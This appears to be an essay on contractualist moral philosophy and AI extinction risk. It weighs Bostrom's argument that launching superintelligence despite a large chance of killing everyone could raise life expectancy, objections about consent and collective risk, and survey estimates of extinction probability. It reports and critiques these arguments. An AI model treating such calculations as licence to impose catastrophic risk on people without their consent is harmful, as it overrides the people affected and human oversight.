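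This may take many lotteries. If every city faced an independent 0.05% risk, the government would need to protect about 2,000 cities for a 63% chance of saving at least one, and about 6,000 for a 95% chance. If each project costs as much as one treatment, funding 6,000 projects would mean that 6,000 people in Donald's position die without treatment. Real floods and earthquakes are common enough that a government could be confident of saving lives with far fewer projects.

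Curran sees a problem with programmes that are likely but not certain to save anyone. A 70% chance of saving lives seems worthwhile, but a complaint of death discounted by 30% is still weaker than Donald's. Curran suggests either accepting this limit or adopting limited aggregation, which would let the slightly discounted complaints add up. More importantly, only ex post contractualists can give any of this reply. Someone who lives under one volcano gains nothing when the government protects a different city, so their ex ante claim remains one in 2,000.

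The other difficulty is what Curran calls piggybacking. Suppose a programme of flood walls and evacuation plans is almost certain to save lives, and an official adds a warning system that doesn't work. If the system doesn't interfere with the rest of the programme, the enlarged programme is still almost certain to save lives. The useless part is then justified along with everything else, provided nobody has a comparably strong claim to the money it costs. We could require each part to be justified by what it adds. But the volcano project would then have to be justified by its own 0.05% chance of saving anyone, and Donald would win again. Frick's decomposition test, which checks a policy step by step, has the same result. The programme reply therefore seems to work only if we don't assess the parts separately.

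Combining interventions into a programme would not help with AI extinction. Curran says that a programme would need impractically many interventions before we could expect it to save lives. A simpler obstacle is that humanity can go extinct only once. A government that protects thousands of cities can expect some of them to need it, but AI safety work cannot have a higher chance of saving people than their chance of dying without it. If the risk is 10%, even a perfect programme has a 90% chance of saving nobody.

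Curran's second response depends on why the chance of saving anyone is low. Evacuation plans and earthquake-resistant buildings work reliably, and if they save nobody, it is usually because no disaster came. Over a long enough period, one probably will. Curran thinks our chance of saving people in the far future is low because we have so little control over what happens, and waiting longer doesn't make our efforts more likely to succeed.

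This explains why an ex post contractualist might treat the two kinds of work differently, and it avoids piggybacking because it assesses each intervention separately. On the ex ante view, though, the source of the low probability makes no difference. A perfectly reliable measure against a 0.1% risk raises your chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points, and so does a measure with a 1% chance of removing a 10% risk. It is also not obvious that AI safety should be grouped with far-future work. A reliable way of controlling AI systems would have more in common with a good evacuation plan.

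### When the people are alive and the risk is high

In the journal article, Curran considers the objection that many of the risks longtermists worry about may be far from tiny. Curran replies that complaints are weak mainly because we can reduce these risks only slightly, however high they are to begin with. That is plausible for people who will live thousands of years from now, but much less clear for people who might die in the next 25 years, because we can see some of the systems that might kill them and governments can pass laws about those systems.

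Curran's own examples don't illustrate the reply well. The pill in Chancy Treatment removes the whole risk, and the donation to AI research halves it, so both are very effective. The complaints are weak only because the risks were tiny to begin with. If the donation halved a 1% risk instead of a one-in-a-million risk, each person would gain 10,000 times as much.

The table uses the reference probabilities to show how effective AI work would have to be to match the nets. Its second column gives the assumed one-in-10,000 reduction as a share of the starting risk.

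| Extinction risk over 25 years | One-in-10,000 reduction as a share of the risk | Share to remove to match the average person under a net | Share to remove to match a young child under a net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 82% | impossible |
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 32% to 74% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% to 7% |

If the starting risk is 10%, the one-in-10,000 assumption means the work leaves 99.9% of the risk in place. That could easily be true of a single grant, but it would be pessimistic about everything governments and AI companies could do together. If the starting risk is 0.1%, even eliminating it would do less for each person than a bed net does for a young child.

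If contractualists compare people only one at a time, reducing AI risk still does not rank ahead of curing a dying patient. Eliminating a 10% risk of extinction would give each of us a tenth of what the patient gets from a certain cure.

Limited aggregation makes the starting risk matter much more. Suppose that AI work could halve a 10% risk, which would give everyone a one-in-twenty better chance of survival. If Harry had a one-in-twenty chance of dying as he crossed the road, few people would say that he had to cross. Everyone's claims might then be strong enough to add together, and eight billion of them would easily outweigh the claims of Curran's ten patients. (The test is only a minimum requirement, so passing it doesn't prove that the claims can be added.)

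Even the one-in-10,000 reduction might be justified when the alternative is bed nets. A young child gains only 32 to 74 times as much from a net as each person gains from the reduction, whereas a dying patient gains 10,000 times as much from a cure. If contractualists allowed many people's small gains to add up and outweigh gains 32 to 74 times larger, they could count the reduction as saving about 820,000 lives on average, twelve times as many as GiveWell's grant is expected to save.

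Curran also limits the argument to duties of beneficence and leaves open what people may do for their own sake. The residents under the volcano could pay for the engineering project themselves because each of them thinks it is worth the money. Donald could ask why they don't spend the money on his treatment, but Scanlon's Rescue Principle requires only slight or moderate sacrifices for others. The residents could help him to that extent and spend some of what remains on their own safety.

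## The case that each person has reason to accept the risk

The residents under the volcano would pay to protect themselves. People who care only about their own survival might also choose to run a risk if they stood to gain enough from it. On the ex ante view, you have no complaint against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) if building it gives you better prospects than not building it, however large the risk. Similarly, Ann has no complaint against Vaccine 2 when the alternative is Vaccine 1.

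Bostrom gives the most developed argument that AI is a good bet of this kind. He accepts that superintelligence might kill everyone, but he compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette. A patient with advanced heart disease who puts off a bypass operation probably won't die on any given day, though the risk adds up. Having the operation is far more dangerous than waiting another day, but if it works the patient gains many years. Bostrom thinks we are all in this patient's position, since about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades.

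Bostrom counts only the interests of people already alive, and mostly asks what would raise their average life expectancy. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. In a reply to readers, he added that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view. Although Bostrom does not argue as a contractualist, contractualists can use his models because life expectancy, like a complaint, is worked out within a single life.

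### The gamble in numbers

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine would hold everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, which is roughly the risk for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy as long as

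*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

which means any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life after AI were also twice as good as life now. (These are limits on the risk of extinction, and Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. By the same arithmetic, a deal certain to kill 97% of people would also be worth taking, a problem for the next section.)

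The 97% limit assumes that a year of life in the thirtieth century is worth as much as next year. If people discount future years at 3% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a limit of about 44%, and the limit for a 20-year gain falls from 33% to about 15%.

Most people are also cautious with their lives. Few would toss a coin to decide whether they die now or live twice as long. Bostrom represents this caution by making each extra year worth a little less than the one before, at a rate he takes from health economics. If we apply that rate to the undiscounted life expectancies, the two limits become about 93% and 26%. Even with both discounting and caution, someone offered 20 more years should accept a risk of up to about 11%, which is slightly above the highest of the three reference probabilities.

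### Launching now or later

Since we could launch superintelligence later, Bostrom adds time to the model. Suppose safety research reduces the risk of extinction by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before then.

Take a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year. One year's wait lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. In the same year about 2.5% of people die of other causes, and each of them would have had an 80% chance of surviving an immediate launch, so the wait costs about 2 points as well. The costs and benefits are almost equal, and the best wait is only eight months. With a starting risk of 50%, the first year's wait would gain 5 points and cost 1.25, so it is worth waiting more than nine years. In general,

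*best wait = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]*

Here *p₀* is the starting risk, *r* is the continuous rate at which it falls, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, launching immediately is best.

The table gives the waits Bostrom calculates if the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

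| Assumptions | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after AI | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Risk aversion | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Under the formula, an immediate launch is best at all three reference probabilities if the risk falls by 10% a year. If the risk halves every year, a starting risk of 10% justifies waiting about 19 months, but a starting risk of 1% still doesn't justify any wait. If safety research makes no progress, waiting doesn't reduce the risk, so the only choice is between launching now and never launching. With discounting and no improvement in the quality of life, the formula supports launching now if the risk is 20% and never launching if it is 50%.

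Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a dangerous system becomes available, because researchers can then study the system itself. He summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause before deploying it, typically for a few months or years. In some versions of his model, it is even worth speeding up development to reach that stage sooner.

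### One person at a time

Contractualists can't stop at an average, because a gain to the average person is no answer to someone who loses. But the simple model is easy to apply to individuals:

*acceptable risk = 1 − (years left without AI ÷ years left with AI)*

The first column of results assumes that AI adds 20 years of life. The other columns show how much extra life AI would have to provide, if all went well, to make each reference probability worth accepting.

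| Years left without AI | Acceptable risk for 20 more years | Extra life needed at 0.1% | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25% | 22 days | 7 months | 6 years 8 months |
| 40 | 33% | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years 5 months |
| 8 | 71% | 3 days | 1 month | 11 months |

The prospect of a longer life is a far better reply to the complaint about extinction than Tom's $5,000 of software. Even for someone with 60 years left, a 1% risk is worth taking if AI would add more than seven months to their life, which seems achievable for a technology that might cure most diseases.

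However, the case depends on each person receiving the extra years, and Bostrom's model assumes that everyone who survives the launch does. Suppose someone with 60 years left has only a one-in-ten chance of getting the treatment that adds 20. Their expected gain is then two years, and the highest risk worth accepting drops from 25% to about 3%. Jeb, the Amish farmer, might refuse the treatment, in which case no risk is worth accepting for him.

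### The young and the dying

Comparing launch with never building superintelligence also makes the case for launching look stronger than it is. A young person can agree that the gamble is better than never having superintelligence and still object to taking it this year.

Suppose waiting five years would remove all risk of extinction. Lena is 20 and healthy, with 60 years left and about a 0.35% chance of dying during the wait. George is about 80, with 8 years left on average and about a 46% chance of dying during the wait if his risk of death stays constant. A successful launch would give anyone still alive 20 more years.

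George loses 46% of those 20 years to the delay, or 9.3 years on average, and Lena loses 26 days. With an immediate launch that carries a 1% risk of extinction, Lena loses 1% of the 80 years she would otherwise have, or 292 days, and George loses 1% of 28 years, or 102 days. Each person's net complaint is their larger loss minus their smaller one.

| Extinction risk removed by waiting | Lena's complaint against launching now | George's complaint against waiting |
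|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 days | 9 years 3 months |
| 1% | 9 months | 9 years |
| 10% | 7 years 11 months | 6 years 6 months |

The two complaints are equal at a risk of about 8.7%. Below that, a contractualist who compares people one at a time has to side with George, even if he is the only old man on Earth and billions are like Lena. Above it, the contractualist has to side with Lena, even if almost everyone is George's age. With Bostrom's 1,400 years in place of the extra 20, George has much more to lose by dying early, and the complaints are equal at about 23%. Lena would then lose no life expectancy by waiting, because her annual risk of death is already as low as Bostrom assumes superintelligence would make it.

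Bostrom recognises this conflict. He says that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. He adds that measures of social welfare in the public policy literature often give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, which here would favour launching sooner.

That argument requires deciding whether Lena or George is worse off. George has fewer years ahead of him, but Lena has had fewer so far. Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived longer weakens a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without treatment. There is only one dose of a therapy that would let one of them live to 50. It seems implausible that the younger one has a stronger claim to it.

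Lena's position would be stronger on what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. If so, George's complaint against waiting would almost disappear. Bostrom thinks the view is tempting because old age now tends to bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites Tsevat and colleagues, who asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would trade for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most a month.

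The complaint formula also ignores a difference between Lena and George that many people would consider important. Lena objects that the launch might kill her, while George objects that the delay might leave him to die of something else. In ordinary surgery, the patient who takes the risk is the one who stands to benefit, but launching early for George's sake imposes the risk on Lena as well. Anyone who thinks killing is harder to justify than failing to save will give George's complaint less weight, but at a 1% risk they would have to cut it to less than a twelfth of its size before Lena's became stronger.

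### Whether waiting would work

The example assumes that a five-year delay would last five years and make AI safe. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. AI development might move to less cooperative countries or into secret military programmes. If computer hardware kept improving during the pause, AI progress might be dangerously sudden afterwards. A temporary pause might also become permanent, partly because the people in charge would probably be neither very old nor very ill, so waiting a little longer would always suit them.

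In the LessWrong forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) makes a similar argument about money. On this view, AI is advancing quickly because of a wave of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause now would probably cause an AI winter, a long period of little funding and slow progress.

Lena's complaint is quite sensitive to the chance that a pause becomes permanent. If immediate launch carried a 1% risk of extinction, even a 4% chance of permanence would make a pause no better for her than launching. At a 10% risk, a pause would be worth it for her unless that chance was above 40%.

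Lena and George might also live longer without superintelligence. Suppose ordinary medicine, perhaps with help from less powerful AI, would eventually provide 15 of the 20 extra years. Lena then has 75 years left without superintelligence and 80 with it, so the highest risk she should accept drops from 25% to about 6%.

Bostrom agrees that this could change the answer a lot. If we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of us would still be alive. He doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then time to reach most people. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, so his main tables show what we should do if it doesn't happen.

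### Asking people first

People might understand all of this and still refuse the gamble. In his reply to the paper, Häggström objects that Bostrom considers almost nothing about people except their wellbeing, and never mentions asking for their consent. Häggström imagines asking an average person what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He guesses that they would be more likely to think the question crazy than to name a figure, even one as low as 1%. If he is right, a developer who went ahead anyway would have to claim to know people's interests better than they do, and Häggström rejects paternalism that puts everyone's life at stake.

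Bostrom partly anticipates this. He says that people's stated preferences may differ from their self-interest because they disagree about the facts, misunderstand what is good for them or care about others. An old man might want a later launch for his granddaughter's sake, but she may want an earlier one for his, and Bostrom thinks such concerns roughly cancel out. He leaves aside people's concern for future generations. When a reader complained that the surgery analogy left no room for the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that the patient "presumably gets to make the final decision", and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the choice, whoever ought to make it.

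This reply is a significant concession, because a bet that is good for Lena gives her a reason to take it but doesn't obviously entitle a company to take it for her. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even when the operation is clearly her best chance of survival. This problem is easy to miss in Frick's vaccine case because the patients are children and somebody has to decide for them. Adults could refuse Vaccine 2, but nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone.

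But the medical rule can't simply be extended to the whole world, because one person's veto would also decide for George, who might die waiting. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that consent should not be called informed consent unless each individual has a right to opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025, he saw neither condition being met.

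For a contractualist, a vote or poll would be useful evidence about what people stand to gain. For example, someone who does not want to live much beyond 90 loses less by waiting than the formula implies. But a vote or poll would not show whose objection is reasonable, because people may misjudge the odds and refuse a good bet or accept a bad one. On the figures above, Lena could refuse a 1% risk and George's complaint would still outweigh hers. Those who find that unacceptable probably think that people have a right to decide about risks to their own lives, which a comparison of expected years leaves out.

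## Whether it matters that everyone would die together

A launch with a 1% risk of extinction would reduce the life expectancy of Lena, who is 20 and healthy, by 292 days. A launch that was certain to kill one person in every hundred, chosen at random, and leave everyone else unharmed would reduce it by the same amount. Most people would probably say that these launches are very different, and some regulators give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. Contractualists can agree that the difference matters only if it affects the complaint that some individual could make.

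If we add up everyone's individual probability of dying, we get the expected number of deaths. It follows that

*average individual risk = expected deaths ÷ population*

This holds whether people die separately or together, because the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on how its parts are connected. Here are three ways of endangering 8.2 billion people:

| Risk | Expected deaths | Each person's risk | Likely result |
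|---|---|---|---|
| A 1% chance that everyone dies | 82 million | 1% | Nobody dies |
| A separate 1% chance of death for each person | 82 million | 1% | Within about 30,000 of 82 million deaths |
| The certain death of 82 million people chosen at random | 82 million | 1% | Exactly 82 million deaths |

On the ex ante view, everyone has the same complaint in all three cases. A complaint against extinction therefore avoids the probability discount only if extinction is probable enough, and the fact that everyone would die does not make the complaint stronger. If the chance of extinction were one in a million, each person's complaint would be as weak as a complaint against a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a car accident.

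### Dust, Wheel, Guns and Gas

Ex post contractualists can distinguish such risks. The standard test cases come from Otsuka's *Risking life and limb* (2015), and Steuwer retells them and adds one more. A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the American Midwest, and the government has two ways to avert the disaster. One will release a hazard over Florida that is certain to make a man named Bob Johnson lose his leg. The other will endanger the forty million people of California, in a way that varies from case to case.

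- **Dust:** A dust cloud will kill exactly one Californian, who has a genetic predisposition that nobody can detect in time.
- **Wheel:** A gigantic roulette wheel in the sky will drop a ball on one Californian at random.
- **Guns:** A gun points at each Californian, and each gun has a separate one-in-forty-million chance of firing.
- **Gas:** A gas has a one-in-forty-million chance of turning toxic, in which case it will kill every Californian.

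Steuwer adds Gas, a case that resembles extinction on a smaller scale. In all four cases, the expected number of deaths is one, and as far as anyone can tell, each Californian has a one in forty million risk of dying. Frick's version of ex ante contractualism therefore implies in every case that we should put Californians at risk to save Johnson's leg.

Otsuka thinks we should sacrifice Johnson's leg in both Dust and Wheel. Steuwer, who defends a different ex ante view, agrees about Dust, because one Californian is already doomed even though we can't say who. In Wheel nobody is doomed beforehand, and Steuwer would save Johnson's leg. If the ball then killed you, we could point out that you would not have been allowed to save yourself by sacrificing his leg. If you had been the only person who could call an ambulance to save his leg, you would have had to call it, even if there was a tiny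 chance that it would skid and kill you.

### How the ex post view reads them

An ex post contractualist could say that a future victim's complaint counts only if someone is certain to be harmed. That would forbid Wheel and allow Guns, since there is a 37% chance that none of the guns fires. But if the roulette ball had a tiny chance of missing everyone, harm would no longer be certain, and Wheel would be allowed too. It is hard to believe that such a small change could make Wheel permissible.

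Steuwer suggests a better method. For each possible outcome, rank the Californians from worst off to best off. "The worst-off Californian" is then a label that picks out different people in different outcomes, and we can ask how likely it is that whoever bears the label dies. If death is the only harm, the person in place *k* on the list dies whenever at least *k* people die:

*complaint of the person in place k = probability that at least k people die × badness of death*

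| Case | Worst off | Second | Third | Last | Sum of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Guns | 63% | 26% | 8% | almost 0 | 1 |
| Gas | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 |

The probabilities on the list always add up to the expected number of deaths, but the more closely people's fates are correlated, the more evenly the probabilities are spread and the weaker the strongest complaint becomes. In Gas everyone shares one fate, so the ranking makes no difference and the ex ante and ex post views coincide, as they did in Curran's all-or-nothing version of the pill case.

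By the same method, if 82 million people worldwide are certain to die, the first 82 million places on the list each carry a complaint of death at full strength. If there is instead a 1% chance of extinction, every place carries a complaint only a hundredth as strong. So ex post contractualists who discount in this way should find the extinction risk much easier to justify than the certain deaths. Dying together makes no difference on the ex ante view and makes the risk easier to justify on this one, so neither view supports the common feeling that dying together is worse.

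### Two principles that cannot both be right

Steuwer thinks that ex post contractualists have good reason to accept two principles. The first, Ex Post Discounting, is the method just described. The second, Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss, requires us to treat two cases alike if they have the same expected loss and differ only in how the possible losses are spread across outcomes. It rests on the idea that a death is equally bad for the person who dies no matter how many others die.

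These principles conflict in Gas. Equal Treatment implies that anyone who thinks we should take Johnson's leg in Wheel must say the same about Gas, because one death is expected in each. But under Ex Post Discounting, the complaints in Gas are each discounted for a one-in-forty-million probability, which makes them far weaker than Johnson's. We could reach the verdict that Equal Treatment requires by adding the forty million complaints together, but then it is hard to see why we may not also add together the complaints of the football viewers in Transmitter Room.

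Perhaps the Californians are different because they could lose their lives, while the viewers would lose only fifteen minutes of football. Someone who accepts limited aggregation might say that even a tiny risk of death is serious enough to be added up and weighed against the loss of a leg. One of Steuwer's objections is that an ex ante contractualist could say the same about Wheel, which would remove one of the main reasons for preferring the ex post view. Another is that tiny risks would then count in choices where they seem irrelevant. Suppose you can save only one of two dying people, and saving the first means calling an ambulance that has a minute chance of running somebody over. If such risks always counted, you would have to save the second person for that reason alone.

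Steuwer concludes that ex post contractualists should permit Gas and give up Equal Treatment. They then have to accept that the first death in a disaster counts for more than any further one. They also can no longer use one of their favourite criticisms of the ex ante view, that it neglects victims we can't identify, because they now do the same in Gas.

### Giving up equal treatment

Victor Tadros, as Steuwer reports, compares an option that is certain to kill exactly one person with an option that has a 75% chance of killing at least one and a 25% chance of killing two. The expected number of deaths is one either way. Tadros prefers the second option because he thinks we have a special reason to avoid situations in which someone is sure to be harmed. Two people who die together are still separate people, and neither suffers a double loss. Steuwer accepts this last point but thinks it supports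 the opposite conclusion. If each death matters for the sake of the person who dies, the second victim's death should count as much as it would have done alone. Steuwer seems right. Taken to its limit, Tadros's reasoning, which is meant to respect individuals, would favour a 1% risk of extinction over the certain death of 82 million people.

Zameska rejects Equal Treatment for a different reason. In Zameska's example, you must either pull the trigger once on a six-chamber revolver that holds one bullet and points at a person in front of you, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. The expected loss is the same. Zameska says you should destroy the box, because if it is empty and you pull the trigger instead, you will have endangered a real person for the sake of nobody. Contractualists owe justification to actual people, and the person in front of you is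 the only one you can be sure exists. Zameska accepts that the argument seems to require destroying the box even if it might hold a hundred people, and blames this on the contractualist ban on adding complaints together.

Whatever we conclude about the box, everyone now alive is like the person facing the revolver, in that we know they exist and are unsure only about what will happen to them. Zameska works with a version of the ex post view that does not discount their complaints for improbability. (Zameska does suggest that we might discount the complaints of people who may not exist, which would cut the complaint from the box to a sixth.) In Gas, this version seems to give forty million people a full-strength complaint of death, so Johnson would lose his leg. It would condemn a 1% risk of extinction just as firmly, and also a one-in-a-trillion risk. It is then fully open again to the objection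 that the ex post view forbids flying.

Suikkanen tries to combine the two views by letting people complain about both the harm they actually suffer, at full strength, and the risk they have had to live under. If a man plays Russian roulette with a gun pointed at you, you can object to the danger even if the gun doesn't fire, and to the harm as well if it does. In Mass Vaccination, a child whom Vaccine 1 leaves with a paralysed leg can complain about the paralysis and about having faced a certainty of it. A child who dies after receiving Vaccine 2 can complain about dying and about having faced a 0.1% risk of death. If complaints about serious risks are strong enough, the first child's combined complaint is greater, and the hybrid view implies that we should choose Vaccine 2, as the ex ante view does.

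Suikkanen was writing before Steuwer introduced Gas, and it is not obvious what the hybrid view implies there. If the gas stays harmless, the Californians can complain only about a minute risk, and Johnson's leg matters more. If it turns toxic, each of them has a full-strength complaint about dying. We have to choose without knowing which will happen, and under the hybrid view we may not discount the deaths for being unlikely. Suikkanen can often avoid this problem by asking how frequently a general principle would harm people over many similar cases, but there will not be many similar extinctions. The view also leaves much open about how to weigh complaints about risk. Suikkanen counts it as a strength that some version of the view will match whatever verdicts we find plausible, but then we must decide about Gas before we can choose a version.

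The ex post view has a further difficulty that doesn't arise with extinction. In another of Steuwer's cases, every Californian will lose a little finger unless the authorities treat the water with a chemical that has an independent one-in-forty-million chance of killing each person. If the state uses the chemical, there is a 63% chance that somebody will die, but if Santa Barbara County uses it for its 450,000 residents, the chance is only slightly over 1%. An ex post contractualist might therefore have to forbid the state to use the chemical but allow every county to use it, although each person's risk is the same either way. When a risk would kill either everyone or no one, as with extinction, the chance that somebody dies is the same for one county as for the whole state, so it doesn't matter how many people we consider at once.

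### Raising the probability in Gas

One in forty million is far below any of the reference probabilities for AI extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that losing a leg is a tenth as bad as dying. Johnson's complaint is then a tenth as strong as a complaint against certain death, and if the gas has a probability *p* of turning toxic, each Californian's complaint is *p* times as strong. The Californians' complaint therefore outweighs Johnson's only when *p* exceeds 10%. At 9%, we would still have to spare the leg, even though the expected number of deaths would be 3.6 million.

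In a real extinction, Johnson would be in danger too. He would lose a tenth of a life's value if we took his leg, but he would also escape the risk *p*, so his net complaint is 0.1 − *p*. Everyone else's complaint against the gas is still *p*, so the two complaints are equal when *p* is 5%.

| Badness of losing a leg, compared with death | Limit if only Californians are at risk | Limit if everyone is at risk, including Johnson |
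|---|---|---|
| One-hundredth | 1% | 0.5% |
| One-tenth | 10% | 5% |
| One-fifth | 20% | 10% |

It matters in one respect that everyone is exposed to the danger. Nobody gets the benefit without sharing the risk, which weakens the case for imposing it. But the same would be true if everyone faced a separate risk of the same size, so this doesn't depend on everyone dying together.

Even with a limit of 5%, the ex ante view would tell us to accept 328 million expected deaths to save one man's leg if the whole world faced a 4% chance of extinction. Limited aggregation lowers the limit. Suppose complaints may be added up once they are at least a tenth as strong as the strongest one on the other side, which is again only a sample value. In the Californian version, people's complaints then start to count at a 1% risk of death each, which adds up to 400,000 expected deaths. This limit seems roughly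 right, since few people would say you must run a 1% risk of death to save a stranger's leg, but most would say you must accept a risk of one in forty million.

Steuwer considers a milder version of the problem, in which the roulette wheel drops ten balls and kills ten people. Each Californian's risk is still only one in four million, and Steuwer would still save Johnson's leg. Saying instead that the ten statistical lives matter more than the leg would make our preferences circular. Most of us would approve of a vaccine that spared all forty million Californians a two-month limp, even if it had a one-in-four-million chance of killing each of them and so killed about ten. Most contractualists would also save Johnson's leg before preventing any number of temporary limps. Steuwer allows that with enough statistical victims we should depart from contractualism, just as many people think that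 rights may give way to prevent a catastrophe. A disaster on the scale of extinction is an obvious candidate, but the reason for preventing it would then be the number of deaths rather than anyone's complaint.

### Is it any worse to kill 97% of people for certain?

In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below about 97%. A reader of the paper noticed that the same calculation applies to killing 97% of people for certain and giving the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Under either that deal or a 97% risk of extinction, someone who would otherwise have 40 years left can expect 42, which is 3% of 1,400.

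The reader thought that nearly everyone would find the second deal, killing 97% of people, abhorrent, but argued that the first, a 97% risk of extinction, is worse. About 246 million people would survive the killing and could have children and rebuild, whereas nobody could if we took the gamble and lost. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore accept Bostrom's gamble only if they would also accept the mass killing. To try to remove other differences between the deals, the reader suggested choosing the survivors at random, so that everyone has the same chance, or in clusters, so that families and friends stay together.

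The challenge also holds for less extreme numbers. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's basic timing formula is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. A certain loss with the same expected death toll would kill 2.6 billion people.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only what would raise life expectancy, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technological progress continue, even if the results are equally good or bad. He also pointed out that a fair lottery gives people equal chances but leaves them with extremely unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians care about.

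The first reply is fair as a defence of Bostrom, but ex ante contractualists can't use it, because they think that what we can justify to people depends on their prospects. The second works better for a government that declines to interfere than for a company that launches the system itself. The third identifies a real difference between the deals, but that difference counts in favour of everyone dying together, while the loss of future generations counts against it.

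Either deal gives everyone two more years of life expectancy, so on the ex ante view nobody has a complaint against either. Frick's decomposition test offers one way to resist this. Steuwer retells a possibly untrue story about an Allied air base in the Second World War whose pilots had only a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. If half of them, chosen by lot, had flown with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, the other half could have stayed at home, raising each pilot's chance of survival before the draw to one in two. The base refused. Frick's test explains why, because once the lots are drawn, we have to justify each take-off to a pilot who is certain to die. The test would also rule out drawing up a list of 97% of humanity and then killing the people on it, but not using a device that selects and kills its victims in a single step, as the roulette wheel does.

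The ex post view does not obviously do better. Each victim of the mass killing loses 40 years, and each survivor would lose 1,360 extra years if we refused the deal. If we compare people one at a time and count only years, the survivor has the stronger complaint. To reject the deal, an ex post contractualist would have to treat a year taken by killing as at least 34 times as important as a year that someone never receives. At a 97% risk, an ex ante contractualist could reject both deals by giving years taken by killing only about 5% more weight, because the expected gains and losses are almost equal. At a 50% risk, the ex ante contractualist would also need a weight of 34.

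Contractualists also can't appeal to the future that 246 million survivors might build, which is the reader's own explanation of why extinction is worse. That future is neither a burden nor a benefit to anyone the launch would kill, so Scanlon's ban on impersonal reasons excludes it from the comparison.

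## Whose estimate of the extinction probability counts

An immediate launch with a 10% risk of extinction would reduce 20-year-old Lena's life expectancy by eight years, ten times as much as a launch with a 1% risk. Well-informed people's estimates of the risk from AI differ by much more than a factor of ten, so contractualists have to decide whose estimate determines the strength of her complaint.

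### What people have estimated

Published estimates are hard to compare because they concern different events. Some people estimate the chance of human extinction, while others estimate the chance of an AI takeover or of a "catastrophe" that most people might survive.

Few estimates are about extinction alone. In September, McGreevy (2026) reported one in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%. Others come from a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants, where the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) gave 0.38%. Even without the highest and lowest 5% of answers, the estimates ranged from under one in a million to 37%. The participants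 did not converge despite months of debate and incentives to persuade one another. We can't use their track records to decide whom to trust either, because experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

In the best-known survey, conducted in 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that progress in AI would lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. People unconcerned about AI might have abandoned the survey, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* calculates that the median would still be 5% even on the most pessimistic assumptions about dropouts. A bigger problem is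 that the question sets no deadline and includes outcomes in which people are disempowered but survive, so the answers are not estimates of anyone's risk of being killed.

The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event began, though these people had chosen to attend. Language models agree with one another much more closely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median of 10% across 241 models, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. This is weak evidence because the models learned from much the same text, which probably included the human estimates.

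The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates. In one survey published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

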